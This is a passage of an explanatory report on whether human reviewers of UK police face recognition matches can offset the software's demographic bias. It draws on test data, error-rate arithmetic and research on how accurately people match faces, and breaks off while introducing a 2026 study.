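# Human review of automated face matches: can more careful operators offset a biased system?

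## What an automated match is and what the reviewer is asked to do

Face recognition software estimates how alike two images of faces are. Police forces use it mostly to identify unknown people. They submit a picture of the person, and the software compares it with stored pictures of named people and returns the closest ones. An automated match is one of those returned pictures. It means that the two images scored as similar, which can also happen when they show different people.

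Some systems act on the similarity score alone. An airport e-gate, for example, may treat a traveller as the passport holder once the score passes a set level. Noyes and Moreton, in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, a submission to a parliamentary committee in September 2021, call this a "lights out" system and add that police seldom work this way. In police work, a person whom police call an operator, or more generally a reviewer, looks at the returned pictures and decides which of them, if any, shows the person sought. When tests show that the software makes more mistakes on some groups of people than on others, police forces and ministries tend to point to the reviewer as the protection. How much protection the reviewer provides depends first on what the system shows them.

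### One search of the Police National Database

UK police forces share intelligence through the Police National Database. It went live in 2011, after an inquiry into the murder of two schoolgirls in Soham recommended a national view of local police records, and gained a facial search in 2013. According to the *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the software, published by the Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, police run about 25,000 searches a month against some 19 million custody images, which are photographs of people detained at a police station. POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, puts the figure at over 16.5 million facial records. The Metropolitan Police ran 31,078 searches in 2023–24 and Police Scotland ran 3,813, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*.

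Suppose a shop's camera films a burglar. An investigator takes a still from the footage, called the probe image, and sends it to a colleague trained to run the search. The probe image may be blurred, badly lit or shot from above, and the custody photograph it ought to match may be old. The Home Office's plain-language guide, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), cites as a success a match between camera footage and a custody photo taken 14 years earlier.

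The software finds the face in the still and converts it into a numerical code. It then compares that code with the codes of the custody images, which form the reference database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. Noyes and Moreton warn that the features the code is based on are unlikely to be the eyes, nose and mouth that people attend to. A reviewer therefore cannot retrace the software's comparison to find an error, and has to make a new comparison by eye.

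The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the full account of the test, explains that two settings determine the candidate list, the set of custody images that a search returns. One is the number of top-scoring images to return. The laboratory assumed up to 200 and noted that real lists may be somewhat shorter. The other is the threshold, the score an image must reach to be returned.

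The choice between these settings changes the reviewer's job. A list of fixed length is always full, even when the burglar has never been in custody and every face on it is wrong, whereas a list with a threshold can be empty. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a software vendor's article, cites inspectors' figures showing that 74% of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 returned at least one possible match. The searches that returned none suggest that many used a threshold, though a search also returns nothing when the software finds no usable face in the picture. The laboratory did not publish the threshold that police use.

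Most of the faces on a long list must be wrong. The database may hold several photographs of the burglar, but the rest of the list shows other people, whom the software picked out of millions because they look like the burglar. The National Physical Laboratory found that most of these people also belong to the same demographic category as the person in the probe image. So the reviewer is choosing at most one person from a set of lookalikes, and must be able to answer "none of these".

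If the reviewer confirms a match, it goes to the investigating officer, who looks at the two images again. The officer receives only matches that a colleague has already accepted, and so knows the first verdict before looking. The officer is then supposed to look for corroboration, meaning evidence for the identification that does not come from the face match, such as a fingerprint at the shop or a phone record. The Home Office stresses in the *Summary* that police treat search results as intelligence, not evidence, and that nobody makes a decision based solely on a potential match.

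A reviewer can remove a wrong face from the list but cannot add the right one if the software left it out. The closest remedy comes before the review, when a user can mark the position of the eyes by hand and run the search again if the software has trouble with a probe image.

It is harder to establish how well prepared the reviewers are. The Home Office says all users of the database receive training from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales. Noyes and Moreton told Parliament in 2021 that the UK had no national requirement for training or qualification in operating face recognition or reviewing its results. They had also run a workshop for UK police officers in February 2020 and found that the officers had a limited understanding of both the technology and human face recognition, although many were already using the software. Both accounts can be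 true, since they are four years apart and a course on using a database does not test whether someone can tell two similar strangers apart.

### Live and officer-initiated use

The search just described is retrospective, meaning it takes place after the crime and uses an existing picture. Police in Britain use face recognition in two other ways, and the reviewer has much less time in both.

In live face recognition, a camera films people as they walk past, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people police want to find in that operation. When a face scores high enough, officers nearby receive the camera still and the watchlist photograph side by side. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, the officer should then decide whether the alert is reasonable, then whether to engage the person, and only then what action to take. The person is walking away while the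 officer decides. The account includes no second reviewer, and any further enquiry starts with speaking to the person in the street.

The share of correct matches also differs between live and retrospective review. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true. A live reviewer judges one pair of faces at a time, and the pair nearly always matches, while a retrospective reviewer with a long candidate list sees nearly all mismatches. Evidence about how well people do one of these tasks may not apply to the other.

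Officer-initiated face recognition falls between them. An officer who has stopped someone and cannot establish their name photographs them with a phone app, which compares the photo with images of known people. South Wales and Gwent police use the app, and the Metropolitan Police is trialling it. The wait is short, and unlike any other reviewer, the officer can look at the living face and ask the person questions.

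Retrospective reviewers have nobody waiting in front of them, so in principle they could take as long as they need, but speed is a large part of the tool's appeal. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the search and typically minutes with it.

### The kinds of error

A false positive is a match between images of two different people. A missed match, or false negative, is a failure to return somebody who is in the database. If police raise the threshold, the software produces fewer false positives but more missed matches. Lowering it does the opposite.

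Testers measure the false positive identification rate by searching for people who are not in the database. It is the share of those searches that still return someone above the threshold. They measure the true positive identification rate by searching for people who are in the database, and it is the share of those searches that return the right person. A reviewer has to deal with every wrong person a search returns, but the false positive rate doesn't count them all. A search that returns a dozen wrong people counts once, the same as a search that returns one. The rate also leaves out wrong people returned alongside the right one, because it only covers searches for people who are not in the database.

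Who is harmed by a false positive depends on how the system is used. In live use, it is the passer-by whom an officer stops. In a retrospective search, it is someone in the reference database rather than the person in the probe image. A person whom police once photographed in custody could, as the National Physical Laboratory notes, become a potential suspect in an unrelated crime.

Errors can also be random or systematic. A kitchen scale with a trembling needle has random error. Some readings are a little high and others a little low, so the average of ten will be close to the true weight. A scale that adds 50 grams every time has systematic error, which remains after averaging ten readings or having a second person read the same dial. Bias in face recognition is systematic error, but it occurs more often for some groups of people than for others.

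A human reviewer compares the faces afresh rather than just rechecking the system's score, so the review is in effect a second measurement. It can expose the system's error if the reviewer is accurate enough and not biased in the same direction, and both conditions can be measured.

### The claim of December 2025

On 4 December 2025 the Home Office published the laboratory's results. At one of the thresholds tested, 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database returned a false match, compared with 0.04% for White people. In the *Summary*, the Home Office described this bias more mildly, writing that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some demographic groups.

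In response, the Home Office had bought a replacement algorithm, due for operational trials in early 2026, and had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the search. For the software still in use, it relied on human review. The police had reissued training and guidance to remind users of "long-standing manual safeguards", meaning the visual check by a trained user and the second look by an investigating officer. The Home Office wrote that the police were confident that established training, processes and practices "protect the public from the identified bias".

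The Home Office's factsheet of October 2023 already describes the same two checks, so the only change in December 2025 was a reminder. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, which draws on documents obtained by its reporters and the Guardian, reports that the bias had been known for more than a year. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data protection regulator's deputy commissioner complained that it had heard nothing of the bias until the week before.

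The National Physical Laboratory's test did not support that confidence either, because it measured only the software and expressly excluded the correction of bias by operators. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, was harsher. It concluded that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards, and that the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design". POST has since linked the retrospective software to such a case, the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

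The Home Office also made this claim in stronger and weaker forms. In the *Summary*, the reminder is there to ensure that the bias "does not influence investigations". In a factsheet published the same day, *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), the aim is that the algorithm should not "solely" influence investigations, and the safeguards "reduce the risk" that a wrongly returned image informs a decision. The weaker claim is easy to believe, because any reviewer who rejects some wrong faces reduces the risk.

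These wordings express two different promises. One is that police wrongly pursue fewer people than they would if they acted on the software's output directly. The other is that an innocent person in one group runs no greater risk than an innocent person in another. Review can fulfil the first promise without fulfilling the second. Suppose the database holds equally many people from two groups, and over some period the search wrongly returns 100 people from the first group and 10 from the second. Reviewers examine all 110 and reject nine in ten from each group, so ten people from the first group and one from the second go forward as suspects. This reduces the number of people wrongly pursued from a possible 110 to 11, but members of the first group still run ten times the risk. To equalise the risk, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of the false matches from the first group than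 from the second, which equal care with everyone does not achieve.

A defender of the check could answer that the ratio stops mattering once the numbers are small enough. The laboratory's own definition allows for this, counting a system as equitable when the remaining variation is "inconsequential for the data subject in the operational setting". The Home Office leaned towards the same view in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics*, which spoke of minimising the risk of "any material impact". This position is reasonable, but supporting it requires a count of the people who remain after review, and the Home Office gave none in either the *Summary* or the factsheet. Judging the first promise requires the reviewers' rejection rate, the share of the software's false candidates that they correctly turn down, and judging the second requires that rate for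 each group separately.

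## Working out how much error the reviewer would have to catch

Judging either promise requires knowing how many wrong faces reach the reviewer and which groups they come from. The best public evidence on the software in the Police National Database is the test that the National Physical Laboratory reported in October 2025.

### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The software is version 5.5 of FaceVACS-DBScan ID, from the German company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory tested it with photographs that the Metropolitan Police had collected in 2022 to evaluate a different product. The photographs show 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras or from the police cadets. The reference database held about 180,000 custody images of some 116,000 people, in roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and White women and men.

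To measure false positives, the laboratory ran 3,914 searches without the volunteer's reference photograph in the database. At a threshold of 0.8, 2.7% of these searches returned a wrong person, but the rate varied widely between groups.

| Group | Volunteers | False positive identification rate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 168 | 0.04% | 0.04 |
| Asian | 98 | 4.0% | 1.1 |
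| Black | 111 | 5.5% | 1.5 |
| White women | 82 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| White men | 86 | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| Asian women | 53 | 3.0% | 0.9 |
| Asian men | 45 | 5.3% | 2.2 |
| Black women | 60 | 9.9% | 2.6 |
| Black men | 51 | 0.4% | 0.3 |

The standard error indicates how much a rate would typically change if the laboratory repeated the test with other volunteers. The true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured rate, so for Black women it could plausibly be from 5% to 15%. The range is wide because only 60 Black women took part. Each volunteer supplied about ten photographs, but these are not independent trials, because if a woman resembles somebody in the database, several of her photographs may match that person.

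The White rate is even less certain relative to its size. Its standard error is as large as the rate itself, as it would be if a single White volunteer had produced all of that group's false matches. Dividing 5.5 by 0.04 gives a ratio of nearly 140 to 1, but one more White volunteer with false matches could have halved it. There is clearly a difference, since chance alone would produce so large a gap between White volunteers and the others less than once in a thousand tests.

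Almost all of the combined error rate for Black people comes from women, whose rate was about 25 times that of Black men. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, though that difference could be due to chance. On these figures, if a force told its reviewers to take extra care with Black faces, they would spend much of that effort on Black men, for whom the software seldom made mistakes, and would overlook Asian men.

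These searches were easier than many that police run. The volunteers' eyes were about 200 pixels apart in the pictures, and photographers retook any phone picture that came out blurred. A still of a burglar from a shop camera may be far worse. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives examples of very small images and turned heads raising the number of false matches. The National Physical Laboratory did not test Cognitec's software on such stills.

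The laboratory chose a setting of 0.8 because the differences between groups were large enough to measure there, whereas at 0.9 no group had any false positives. The rates therefore describe one setting, which may not be the one police use. They also describe the software alone, so the reviewer's contribution has to be calculated separately.

### What is left after the review

Reviewers turn down some of the wrong faces that the software returns and let the rest through. The error that survives is then:

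residual error = false positive identification rate × (1 − rejection rate)

At the laboratory's rates, the software returns a wrong face in 990 of 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, and in 40 of 10,000 searches for Black men who are not in it. Reviewers who reject 90% of wrong faces let through 99 for the women and 4 for the men. This shrinks the gap between the groups from 950 to 95, but the ratio is still about 25 to 1 because the reviewers remove the same share of errors from each group. Raising the rejection rate to 99% for everyone leaves about 10 and 0.4, the same ratio.

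To bring the women's risk down to the men's, reviewers would have to accept no more than 4 of the 990 wrong faces, a rejection rate of 99.6%. They would then be accepting about one in 250 wrong faces for women while still accepting one in ten for men.

The standard errors make the exact ratio uncertain. If the women's rate were one standard error lower and the men's one standard error higher, the ratio would be about 10 to 1. Shifting both the other way would make it 125 to 1. The conclusion hardly changes, though, because the rejection rate needed for the women's returns only ranges from 99.0% to 99.9%.

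The ratio between two groups' error rates can still matter when both rates are small. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation, distinguishes the absolute difference between two error rates from the relative one. The Federation accepts that a doubled error rate may be insignificant when even the worse-served group suffers only two mistakes per billion searches. Ninety-nine wrong identifications in 10,000 searches are far too many for that reasoning to apply. The Federation adds that a more accurate system may be used more, so the total number of errors can grow even as the rate falls.

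The formula makes the reviewer's task look easier than it is, because it assumes that each of the 990 searches returned only one wrong face. If a search returns five, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of rejecting each, the chance of rejecting all five is only 59%, so at least one innocent person goes forward in the other 41% of such searches.

The calculation also assumes that police use a threshold. If the software instead returns a list of fixed length, the false alarm rate for people who aren't in the database is 100%, as Grother points out. That is true for every group, so the software's bias doesn't show up in this rate. The bias can still affect how closely the returned faces resemble the person in the probe image, and only the reviewer can reject those faces.

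### Who police search for and whose images they hold

The ratio of 25 to 1 comes from equal numbers of searches against a balanced database. Police data are unbalanced, which changes both the number of errors and their distribution.

The National Physical Laboratory examined how the mix of people police search for affects who is wrongly matched, using a threshold of 0.7. With searches spread evenly over the six groups, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked wrong faces and White men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrest figures, Black women made up 9% and White men 29%, so the software would wrongly return more White men than Black women. But White men account for about 69% of those arrests and Black women for about 1%. Black women's share of the wrong faces would therefore be about nine times their share of arrests, while White men's would be less than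 half of theirs.

The number of false positives also depends on the make-up of the database. Grother calculates it by multiplying the make-up of the searches, the rate at which one stranger's face matches another's, and the make-up of the database. In his example, a database holds 20,000 people from a group whose members falsely match each other once in 100,000 comparisons, and 80,000 from a group whose rate is one in 10 million. A search for someone in the smaller group has a 20% chance of returning a wrong person, against 0.8% in the larger. The difference is a hundredfold per comparison but only 25-fold per search, because the database holds a quarter as many faces from the smaller group.

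Applying the same reasoning could change the British figures considerably. If the 19 million images in the Police National Database had the same demographic mix as arrests, it would hold about six times as many pictures of Black women as the test database, and more than fifty times as many of Black men. If police kept the threshold at 0.8, roughly half of the searches for Black women who were not in the database would return a false match, as would a fifth of those for Black men who were not in it. The ratio between the two rates would drop to between 2 and 3 to 1, but both rates would be far higher than in the test.

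This is an illustration, not an estimate of police practice, since police would have good reason to raise the threshold for so large a database. The calculation also assumes that the software compares the probe image with each stored image separately. According to NIST's *Relating 1:1 results to 1:N applications*, most search algorithms work that way but a significant minority do not, and for those only a trial can supply the rates. Still, calculating how much error reviewers must offset requires the makeup of the searches and of the database, as well as the laboratory's table.

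### Differences in other algorithms

Cognitec's software is not unusual in having uneven error rates. NIST tests algorithms that developers submit, using photographs from border crossings and visa-type applications, and uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes searches of 858,098 images against a database of 727,975, and compares false positive identification rates with the rate for East European women. The rate is about 200 times as high for East Asian women in one example, and about 19 times as high for West African women in another. In a more favourable example, the rate is no more than three times as high.

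Part of the 200 reflects the database, which holds 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women, so a search for an East Asian woman has over three times as many chances to produce a false match. By contrast, the database holds only 10,675 West African women, so 19 probably understates how much worse the algorithm is at telling them apart. NIST warns that, for this reason, the rates do not carry over to other databases.

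The ratios can hide high absolute error rates. Grother reports an algorithm that returns a wrong person in one in 16 searches for East Asian women when the threshold is set so that this happens in about one in 500 searches for East European women.

Tests that compare one pair of images at a time are not complicated by the database. The Federation of American Scientists averaged NIST's March 2025 results for the ten best algorithms. False matches were about 23 times as common for West Africans as for East Europeans, 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. For the single best algorithm, the false match rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times that for East European men aged 35 to 50. The Federation cautions that ratios between such narrow groups are noisy, and that cameras, lighting and wrongly labelled photographs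 may differ between countries. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the factor between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice. This was a private remark from an interested party, but NIST's photographs are indeed not operational ones.

By this formula, if reviewers reject 90% of wrong faces from the better-served group, they must reject 93% from the other group to offset a ratio of 1.5, and 97% to offset a ratio of 3. The required rate rises to 99.6% at a ratio of 23 and 99.95% at 200. Extra care with one group might conceivably close a gap of 1.5, but at the larger ratios reviewers could make almost no errors.

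### What a higher rejection rate costs

A reviewer can reach any rejection rate for wrong faces by refusing more matches. Someone who refuses every match rejects 100% of wrong faces, but is useless as a reviewer because they also reject every correct match. Signal detection theory separates this kind of caution from the ability to tell faces apart.

The theory assumes that each pair of images seems more or less similar to the reviewer. Pairs showing the same person usually seem more similar than pairs showing different people, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average similarity the reviewer perceives in each kind of pair, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is how similar a pair must seem before the reviewer answers "match". Instructions to be careful can easily move the criterion, but raising sensitivity takes something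 else, such as a sharper image or greater skill.

Suppose a reviewer's sensitivity is 2, and the impressions made by right and wrong faces each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread. The value 2 is illustrative, not a measurement of police reviewers. With the criterion halfway between the two averages, the reviewer accepts 16% of wrong faces and 84% of right ones. Raising the criterion until the reviewer accepts only 1% of wrong faces cuts the share of right faces accepted to 37%.

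| Wrong faces accepted | Right faces accepted | Left of 990 wrong returns for Black women | Left of 40 wrong returns for Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 84% | 158 | 6 |
| 10% | 76% | 99 | 4 |
| 1% | 37% | 10 | 0.4 |
| 0.4% | 26% | 4 | 0.2 |

To equalize the risk through caution alone, reviewers would have to use a different row of this table for each group. They would accept 10% of wrong faces and 76% of right ones when the picture showed a Black man, but 0.4% and 26% when it showed a Black woman. They would then reject about three in four correct matches of Black women, and much of the harm would fall on those women's victims. To keep accepting 76% of the right faces in both groups, reviewers would need a sensitivity of about 3.4 for Black women against 2 for Black men, so they would have to be much better at telling apart the faces on which the software does worst.

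The investigating officer who receives an accepted match is concerned instead with how likely it is to be wrong. This depends on how often the people police search for are in the database. Suppose that alongside the 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, police run 1,000 for Black women who are. A reviewer performing at the level in the table's second row would accept about 760 correct matches and 99 wrong ones, so about one accepted match in nine would be wrong. If police ran 10,000 searches for women in the database instead of 1,000, about one accepted match in 78 would be wrong, even though the reviewer was no more careful.

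### Why the reviewer tends to err where the software errs

The formula gives the right answer only if the rejection rate is measured on wrong faces that the software returned. Suppose trainers pair strangers at random and reviewers reject 99% of the pairs. Most of those pairs are easy to reject because the two people differ in age, sex or face shape. The software discards such pairs before the reviewer sees them, so the 99% rate is not suitable for the formula.

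The strangers the system returns are lookalikes. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false positives arise mainly because two faces are anatomically similar, even in pristine images. If reviewers who reject 99% of random strangers reject only 70% of these lookalikes, they let through 297 of the 990 wrong returns for Black women, not the 10 that the training result would suggest. A larger database makes the problem worse, since the closest stranger among 19 million images tends to look more like the person being searched for than the closest among 180,000.

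Such errors are correlated, meaning that the reviewer is more likely than average to misjudge a case the software got wrong. The Federation of American Scientists makes this its main argument against relying on a human check, noting that the software tends to fail on hard cases, where people also fail. It adds that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than those of other races, so the reviewer may be biased in the same direction as the software. In the worked example, reviewers who rejected 90% of the men's wrong returns but only 80% of the women's would let through 198 women and 4 men. The review would double the ratio, to about 50 to 1, while still removing most of the errors.

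The reviewer's mistakes need not correlate completely with the software's. Noyes and Moreton observe that software relies on different features from those people attend to, which gives some reason to expect different mistakes. Grother suggests that people may do better than algorithms at ruling someone out, by finding a small feature that is present in one image and absent from the other, and at separating twins and siblings. The National Physical Laboratory had one pair of identical twins among its volunteers, and Cognitec's software scored pictures of the two as highly as it typically scores two pictures of one person, although it never mistook either twin for the other.

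A reviewer can use a mole or a scar to exclude a suspect only if the picture shows it. Grother likewise notes that telling twins apart requires adequate image quality. Blur removes this detail for both the software and the reviewer, so human review is likely to add least in the searches where the software's output should be trusted least.

Correlated errors also limit how much the investigating officer's second look can help. If the officer independently rejected 90% of the wrong faces that the first reviewer had accepted, the 99 women and 4 men would fall to about 10 and 0.4. If the officer found the same faces convincing for the same reasons, the numbers would stay at 99 and 4. The ratio would be about 25 to 1 in either case.

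### Patterns and people the reviewer never sees

Reviewers would have to learn which of their decisions were wrong before they could notice that the software keeps making mistakes with Black women, and adjust. The laboratory knew the answer to all 3,914 searches because it had set them up. A police reviewer who accepts a wrong face finds out only if the investigation clears that person and somebody reports back. A reviewer who rejects the right face may never find out, because the case continues without that lead.

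Examining each pair of images more carefully cannot make up for the bias, which shows up only when someone counts known errors across many searches and sorts them by group. Even though the laboratory knew the correct answer for every search, it could not establish a difference between groups at a threshold of 0.85, because too few false positives occurred.

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, shows how long a pattern can persist without such a count. From 2012 to 2020 it used face recognition to pick out suspected shoplifters, and employees in hundreds of stores acted on the alerts. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, found that the company had no procedure for tracking false alerts or what employees did about them. False positive rates were higher in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities, but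 an employee in one store would have needed figures from other stores to notice the difference. The employees also lacked proper training, so the case doesn't show how expert reviewers would have performed, but even experts in comparing faces would have lacked those figures.

Some of the software's errors never reach a reviewer. At a threshold of 0.9, where the National Physical Laboratory recorded no false positives, the software returned the right person in 99.0% of searches for Asian men who were in the database, 90.5% for White men and 83.0% for Black men. The standard error was 2.9 percentage points for Black men and 0.5 for Asian men. In 10,000 searches per group for men whose pictures police held, the software would miss about 1,700 Black men and 100 Asian men.

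A missed match may benefit the person who was missed, if that person committed the crime, and the harm then falls on the victim and the public. The reviewer cannot reduce this harm, because the share of people correctly identified is the share the software returns multiplied by the share of those the reviewer accepts. Even a reviewer who accepted every correct face would identify no more than 83% of the Black men in the database.

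## How accurately people compare unfamiliar faces

To lower the risk for Black women to that for Black men, reviewers would have to reject 99.6% of the wrong faces the software returns for the women. Their ability to do so depends first on how well people tell strangers apart. Psychologists have measured this for decades, usually by showing people two or more pictures and asking whether they show the same person. In most of these experiments, participants see no score or decision from a computer, so the results reflect their own ability.

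### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

*Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video*, a 1999 paper by Burton, Wilson and colleagues, showed that people are much better at recognizing faces in poor footage when they know the person. Three groups of 20 people watched clips from a cheap security camera of ten lecturers entering a university building. They then looked at good photographs of 20 people and rated how sure they were that each had appeared in the clips. Students whom the lecturers had taught were very accurate, but students from other departments and police officers with an average of 13.5 years' service did poorly.

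That test required people to remember the clips, whereas a reviewer has both pictures on screen. But familiarity also helps when people don't have to remember anything. In *More than a sum of parts*, participants compared photographs with poor-quality CCTV stills. Those who knew the people pictured were right about 90% of the time, and those who didn't did significantly worse on the same images.

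People probably compare familiar faces more accurately because they have learned how those faces vary with light, angle, expression and age. A reviewer with one photograph of a stranger can't tell whether a difference between it and another picture comes from the camera or from a different person. In a 2011 experiment recounted in *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments*, Jenkins and colleagues asked people to sort photographs of Dutch celebrities into one pile per person. Dutch participants correctly made two piles, but British participants, who did not know the celebrities, split photographs of the same person into several. In *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations* (Andrews and Burton, 2013), participants who sorted photographs of two unfamiliar people without knowing how many to expect made 7.5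 piles on average.

Megreya and Burton (2008), in *Matching Faces to Photographs*, argue that people compare strangers' faces as simple visual patterns, without the skill they bring to faces they know. In their earlier experiments, skill with familiar faces did not predict skill with unfamiliar ones. The best predictor was how well someone matched faces shown upside down. If this is right, people can easily mistake two strangers photographed in similar light for one person.

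White, Towler and colleagues told Parliament in September 2021 that most people are poor at comparing unfamiliar faces but think it is easier than it is (*Human oversight of Facial Recognition Technology in forensic applications*).

### Line-ups and candidate lists

Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999), in *Verification of face identities from images captured on video*, measured how often people make mistakes under good conditions. Participants saw a face from high-quality video with ten photographs, and had to decide whether the person was among the ten and, if so, which one he was. The researchers had taken all the pictures on the same day, though with different cameras. Participants still answered wrongly about 30% of the time when the person was among the ten, and when he was not, they picked a stranger about 30% of the time.

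Accuracy fell further when the viewpoint or expression differed. Letting people replay a video clip as often as they liked helped only slightly. Participants relied mainly on the outer features of the face, such as the hair, which a suspect can change.

Seeing the person face to face does not seem to help. Megreya and Burton had men stand beside a screen that showed ten photographs. When the man was not among the ten, participants still picked somebody about 35% of the time, and they did no better than participants who worked from a picture of him. An officer who uses a phone app to identify someone in the street therefore gains little from seeing that person directly.

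In these experiments researchers chose the lookalikes from small sets of volunteers, but software can search millions of faces for closer ones. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on the lists of faces that such a search returns. They used an earlier Cognitec product, which the Australian Passport Office used to catch people applying for a second passport under another name. The researchers searched more than a million passport pictures for matches to real application photographs and kept the eight most similar faces for each. In half the lists they replaced the lowest-scoring face with the applicant's own previous photograph, which was between six and ten years older on average. Participants had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was absent.

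In the first experiment, 36 students with no time limit judged 45% of the lists correctly for adult applicants, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Each list allows nine answers, so these rates are well above chance, but the students still made errors on more than half of the lists. The second experiment compared untrained people with passport staff and allowed 18 seconds per list.

| Group | People tested | Lists judged correctly | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
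|---|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% | 12.8 |
| Passport review staff | 24 | 48.1% | 15.9 |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% | 16.9 |

The review staff had worked at the passport office for eight years on average, and those who used the software checked about 60 such lists a day. The staff did no better than people who had never seen such a list, and longer-serving staff did no better than newer colleagues. People apparently learn very little from practice alone.

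The examiners, who make detailed comparisons in suspected fraud cases, were about 20 percentage points more accurate than everyone else. They missed the applicant just as often but picked a wrong face less often, which is the error police most need to avoid. The reason for their advantage is unclear. They had more training than the review staff, and they worked together and discussed their decisions. The office had not formally selected them for ability, though people who were good at the work may have chosen to stay in it. Because there were only seven examiners, the size of their advantage is also uncertain.

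White and colleagues found similar error rates on lists that did not contain the applicant. If reviewers wrongly choose someone from half of these lists, and each of the eight faces has the same independent chance of being rejected, that chance is about 92%. A reviewer can therefore reject more than nine in ten wrong faces and still choose an innocent person in half of these searches. Police lists can be much longer, which creates more chances for error, although the faces further down should be easier to reject.

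Police might do better than the passport staff if they took more than 18 seconds, but they often work from worse pictures. The researchers also put the right person on half of the lists, whereas police lists may include the right person more or less often.

### Officers, examiners and super-recognisers

Comparing one pair of faces at a time is easier than searching a list, but professional experience helps just as little. For *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) sent 34 students to the desks of 30 passport officers in Sydney. Each student presented a card that brought up either their own photograph or another student's on the officer's screen. The officers accepted 14% of the false photographs and rejected 6% of the genuine ones. Real fraud should be harder to detect, because these photographs were only days old and the experimenters had to choose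 each impostor from only 17 people of the same sex.

In a later test using only photographs, officers took longer than students but were not significantly more accurate overall. The officers averaged 79.2% on the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of photograph pairs, compared with 81.3% for the general population, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all the officers had taken a short course in comparing faces, and their length of service did not predict their accuracy in any of the three tests. White and colleagues suggest that officers don't learn from experience because they seldom find out whether a decision was right. Police reviewers also seldom find out whether their decisions were right.

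Accuracy varies widely between people. Some Sydney officers made no errors, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing gives 50%. In the candidate-list experiment, individual passport staff ranged from 20% to 85% correct. An innocent person's risk of being misidentified may therefore depend heavily on who is on duty. In evidence to Parliament, White and colleagues describe the ability to compare faces as a stable trait, largely genetic and unrelated to general intelligence.

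People at the top of the range are called super-recognisers. Researchers often compare them with forensic facial examiners, who develop their skill through training and practice. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair. Guessing gives 50%. In 2018 Phillips and colleagues gave 20 difficult pairs to 57 examiners, 30 reviewers trained for quicker comparisons, 13 super-recognisers, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students, according to *A Covariate-Adjusted Homogeneity Test with Application to Facial Recognition Accuracy Assessment* (2023). The students' median score was 68%. The examiners, the super-recognisers and the two best of the four algorithms tested scored between 83% and 96%.

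*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) used a proficiency test that forensic laboratories take, again with 20 pairs. Sixteen examiners averaged 91%, 37 super-recognisers 88% and 106 novices 76%, while laboratories that submitted a team's joint answer reached 97%. The examiners reported spending 8.7 hours on the test, or about 26 minutes per pair. At that pace, a candidate list of eight would take three and a half hours. In another test, examiners outperformed students when they had 30 seconds per pair, but not when they had two. Their skill seems to come from slowly comparing one feature after another, so a reviewer in a hurry may not benefit from it.

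Super-recognisers are faster than examiners, taking 1.1 hours over the proficiency test. Seven of them judged 76% of the passport candidate lists correctly, about the same share as the examiners. But they leaned towards answering "same person", and many of their errors were high-confidence false matches, which no examiner made. The examiners also called nearly 10% of the comparisons inconclusive, which super-recognisers almost never did. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, likewise found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends of the scale. An examiner is therefore a safer reviewer for someone wrongly placed on a candidate list, even if both experts have the same average score.

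*A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 examiners outperformed untrained people, even when one of the two faces wore a mask. The evidence is weaker for reviewers, who make quicker comparisons. *Facial feature prioritization by forensic specialists* (Hahn, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research as showing that examiners do better than the public, but that only some groups of reviewers do. The people who check police candidate lists may be examiners or reviewers, and their job title does not show which.

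### When the software chooses the strangers

An AUC does not give the rejection rate, and most tests use pairs that no police system selected. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) came closer to what the formula for residual error requires. They took four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy and collected pairs of different people that each algorithm would wrongly match. They then showed these pairs to 801 untrained volunteers without telling them the algorithm's decision.

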